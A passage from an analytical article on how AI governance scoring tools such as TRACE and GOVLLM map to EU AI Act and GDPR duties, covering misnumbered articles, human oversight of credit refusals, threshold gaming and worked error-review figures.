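| TRACE | Recital 47 is about contesting decisions | Recital 47 is about product safety |
| Robot governance layer | Annex III, point 1 covers robots | Point 1 covers biometrics |
| GOVLLM | Article 9 is the source of the robustness requirement | That is Article 15 |

The AI Omnibus, which changed the date when enforcement starts, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the start date that Pathak gives. Dussert, writing in May, gave the correct new date and noted that the amendment still awaited formal adoption.

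The mistake about Article 13 matters most. The vendor owes the Article 13 duty to the bank, but Pathak writes that high-risk systems must now explain individual decisions on demand to a regulator or an affected person, and presents TRACE as a way to comply with Article 13. A vendor with a perfect TRACE score could still break Article 13 by selling the model without usable instructions, and a bank that relied on the score could overlook its own duty to explain refusals. Pathak's review of the law correctly describes Article 13 as a duty towards deployers such as the bank, so the paper contradicts itself.

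The fraud detector in the TRACE case study checks financial transactions, not people's creditworthiness, so point 5(b) would not cover it even without the exclusion. Because the high-risk duties don't apply to the system, the study can't demonstrate compliance with them. The GDPR may still entitle someone to an explanation of a blocked payment.

A company that followed the wrong paragraph numbers in the TRACE table would file its evidence on overrides under a rule about biometric matches. It might never notice that it had nothing on file for Article 14(4)(d), the rule that does apply to a credit model. Pathak does describe the table as a starting point for legal teams, not legal advice.

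The Act has no general high-risk category for autonomous systems in physical environments, although Qin and colleagues write in their paper on robots that the first category of Annex III covers them. A robot can be high-risk under the product rules of Annex I or because of its use, such as identifying people by their faces.

The AI Omnibus, which came after the paper, changed the rules for machinery. Articles 9 and 12 to 15, which Qin and colleagues match to the parts of their layer in a table, no longer apply directly to AI in machines. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own requirements still apply directly to a surgical robot that counts as a medical device. Anyone who uses the table therefore has to find out which law covers the robot.

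A mapping can also link an article to an activity that does not fulfil it. In GOVLLM, a person must approve a language model before it enters service, and Dussert links this approval to Article 14. The approval is sensible, but Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, so the bank would still need someone who can override individual outputs.

### Is the layer part of the high-risk system?

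Whether a scoring layer is itself high-risk depends on what it does. The law firm William Fry reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a separate AI system can use data from a high-risk system without becoming high-risk itself if its function is strictly limited to something that is not high-risk. A dashboard that shows managers the average refusal rate each week would probably qualify, but a layer that decides which refusals a person will see probably would not, because it and the model jointly influence individual loans.

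If the vendor builds the layer into its product, the layer is one of the oversight measures that the vendor is expected to identify before the sale under Article 14(3). The vendor then has to test the layer along with the model and document both, including how often the layer fails to flag a wrong refusal.

The bank takes a greater risk if it adds a layer that the vendor did not plan for. Suppose the vendor's instructions require an officer to examine every score below 600, and the bank installs a layer so that its officers read only the flagged refusals. Departing from the instructions is itself a breach. The bank may also have changed the system's intended purpose, which includes the vendor's conditions of use. If that change amounts to a substantial modification, the bank becomes the provider.

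A layer that gives officers an extra warning is unlikely to have this effect if they still read every refusal. As with other adjustments, the bank should get the vendor's written approval and ask the vendor to describe the layer in the instructions.

Under the GDPR, the refusals that the layer does not flag are the main concern. If nobody reviews them before they go out, they are solely automated decisions, however carefully officers review the others. A bank that used to read every refusal and now reads only the flagged ones therefore brings most of its refusals under Article 22 and needs a valid exception for them.

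The governance score might itself count as a decision, as the credit score did in *SCHUFA*. If the layer rejects applications with incomplete records and staff nearly always let those rejections stand, the score determines the outcome for those applicants. An outside company that ran the layer as its own scoring service could then be in much the same position as SCHUFA.

### The legal standing of a threshold

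No provision of the AI Act sets a minimum governance score. TRACE's designers chose the limit of 0.25 for its debt score, and Reddit's researchers chose to require 90% support. Pathak reports that the company in the case study settled its thresholds over four weeks of discussion among compliance staff, outside lawyers, engineers and managers. That is a respectable procedure, and a record of it would help to show that the company took care, but the resulting thresholds do not bind an authority or a court.

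Article 9(8) requires the vendor to test its model against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined before testing and that suit the model's purpose. The vendor chooses the thresholds, but an authority can find them too lenient. For example, if the vendor declares that its model may wrongly refuse 30% of reliable borrowers, a result of 29% meets the vendor's target but may still breach the requirement of appropriate accuracy in Article 15.

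A score threshold could gain more legal weight in two ways. If a cited harmonised standard included the threshold, meeting it would help a vendor claim the presumption of conformity. The vendor could also put a threshold in its instructions for use, and the bank would then have to respect it. In Canada, the thresholds in the impact assessment have legal standing because the government's Directive attaches duties to each level of the score.

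### How targets distort scores

A company that has to reach a certain score has a reason to improve it in the easiest way. Pathak asks, as a question for future research, whether a company could improve its debt score without improving its governance. This seems possible under the formula, because it counts only the best explanation of each decision. If the rest of the formula is unchanged, adding an explanation method can lower the debt score but never raise it.

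Suppose one method fails on 30% of decisions, above the limit of 25%. If the company adds a second method that fails equally often but independently of the first, both fail on only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of decisions. With a third such method, all three fail on only 2.7%. Real methods tend to fail on the same cases, so the reduction would be smaller, but the company could still get below the limit without changing the model or giving any applicant a better explanation.

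A company could also get good scores by choosing a lenient judge. When Dussert asked small language models for simple true-or-false verdicts, they tended to answer that a text complied whatever it contained. Dussert changed the format to counter this, but a company under pressure to report good scores has less incentive to do so. As Dussert points out, a judge that approves everything is perfectly consistent but useless, so a steady score does not prove that the judge can recognise a violation.

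The best protection is a blind review of a random sample, reported to someone outside the lending department whose bonus does not depend on the results. If the governance score rises but the sample contains as many errors as before, the bank has probably improved only the score.

### What happens to 400 wrong decisions

Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loan decisions, of which 400 are wrong. A fairly good scoring layer might flag 800 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. The error rate is then 25% among the flagged decisions, compared with 4% overall, so the layer helps to find doubtful cases.

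Officers review the flagged decisions and correct 120 of the 200 wrong ones, or 60%. That leaves 280 wrong decisions in place, including 80 that officers reviewed without catching the error and 200 that no person saw.

| Decisions reviewed | Wrong decisions among them | Corrected | Still wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 chosen at random | 32 | 19 | 381 |
| 800 that the layer flagged | 200 | 120 | 280 |
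| All 10,000 | 400 | 240 | 160 |

With the same number of reviews, the scoring layer leads to about six times as many corrections as random selection, which is a strong reason to use one if the bank can't review every decision. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions would correct twice as many errors as using the layer, but only if officers stayed as careful with more than twelve times the work, and the evidence from busy loan officers makes that doubtful.

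The share of errors that the bank corrects is the share that the layer flags multiplied by the share of flagged errors that officers correct, or 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Raising either factor by half has the same effect. If the layer flagged 300 of the wrong decisions, or if officers corrected 90% of the 200 it already flags, the bank would correct 180. But flagging more errors can lower the officers' success rate. If flagging 300 wrong decisions doubled the number of files to review, and the extra work reduced the officers' success rate to 40%, they would correct 120, the same number as before.

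The table leaves out the errors that reviewers add. The layer also flags 600 correct decisions. If officers wrongly reverse 5% of them, they create 30 new errors, and the net improvement falls from 120 to 90. If they reverse 20%, they create 120 new errors, so the total number of errors is the same as without review, but different applicants are affected.

The bank's dashboard would show only that officers reviewed 800 decisions and reversed some of them. To learn about the 200 errors that nobody saw, the bank would have to check some of the 9,200 decisions that the layer passed. About 2.2% of these are wrong, so checkers who caught every error would find around 11 in a random sample of 500. From that result, the bank could estimate, though only roughly, that the layer had missed between 110 and 360 wrong decisions.

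The example doesn't show that the bank has broken Article 14, which doesn't require a person to approve every decision. But the bank would be wrong to tell an authority that people review its doubtful decisions, because the layer failed to mark half of the wrong decisions as doubtful. Any refusals among the 9,200 also raise the problem of solely automated decisions. An applicant wrongly refused in this group can get the error corrected only by complaining, which depends on an explanation that reveals the error.

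### What a defensible mapping would document

A company can avoid most of the errors above by writing more than the name of a feature beside the number of an article. For each duty, it should record:

- the exact provision, the version of the law it consulted and the date from which the duty applies;
- which system the duty covers, why that system is high-risk, and whether the layer is part of it;
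- who owes the duty, and to whom;
- what evidence the layer produces, where the bank stores it and who outside the team can check it;
- how often that evidence is wrong, including an estimate for the cases that the layer does not flag;
- who chose each threshold, for what reasons, and what happens when a score crosses it;
- what the layer leaves undone, and the person responsible for doing it.

The entries should be specific enough for an authority to test. For the bank's duty to assign competent people to oversight, with the figures from the example, one might read:

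> The bank owes the duty in Article 26(2) of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, for credit model 3.1, which is high-risk under Annex III, point 5(b). The duty applies from 2 December 2027. We treat the scoring layer as part of the system, and the vendor approved this in writing. The layer sends officers about 800 of every 10,000 decisions. In our last test, it flagged half of the wrong decisions, and officers corrected 60% of those. The layer does not train officers or give them time or authority. The head of lending is responsible for all three and limits each officer to 20 files a day. No officer sees the other 9,200 decisions before they take effect, but we check a random sample of 500 of them every quarter. Refusals among the 9,200 are solely automated decisions, and we assess them separately under Article 22 of the GDPR.
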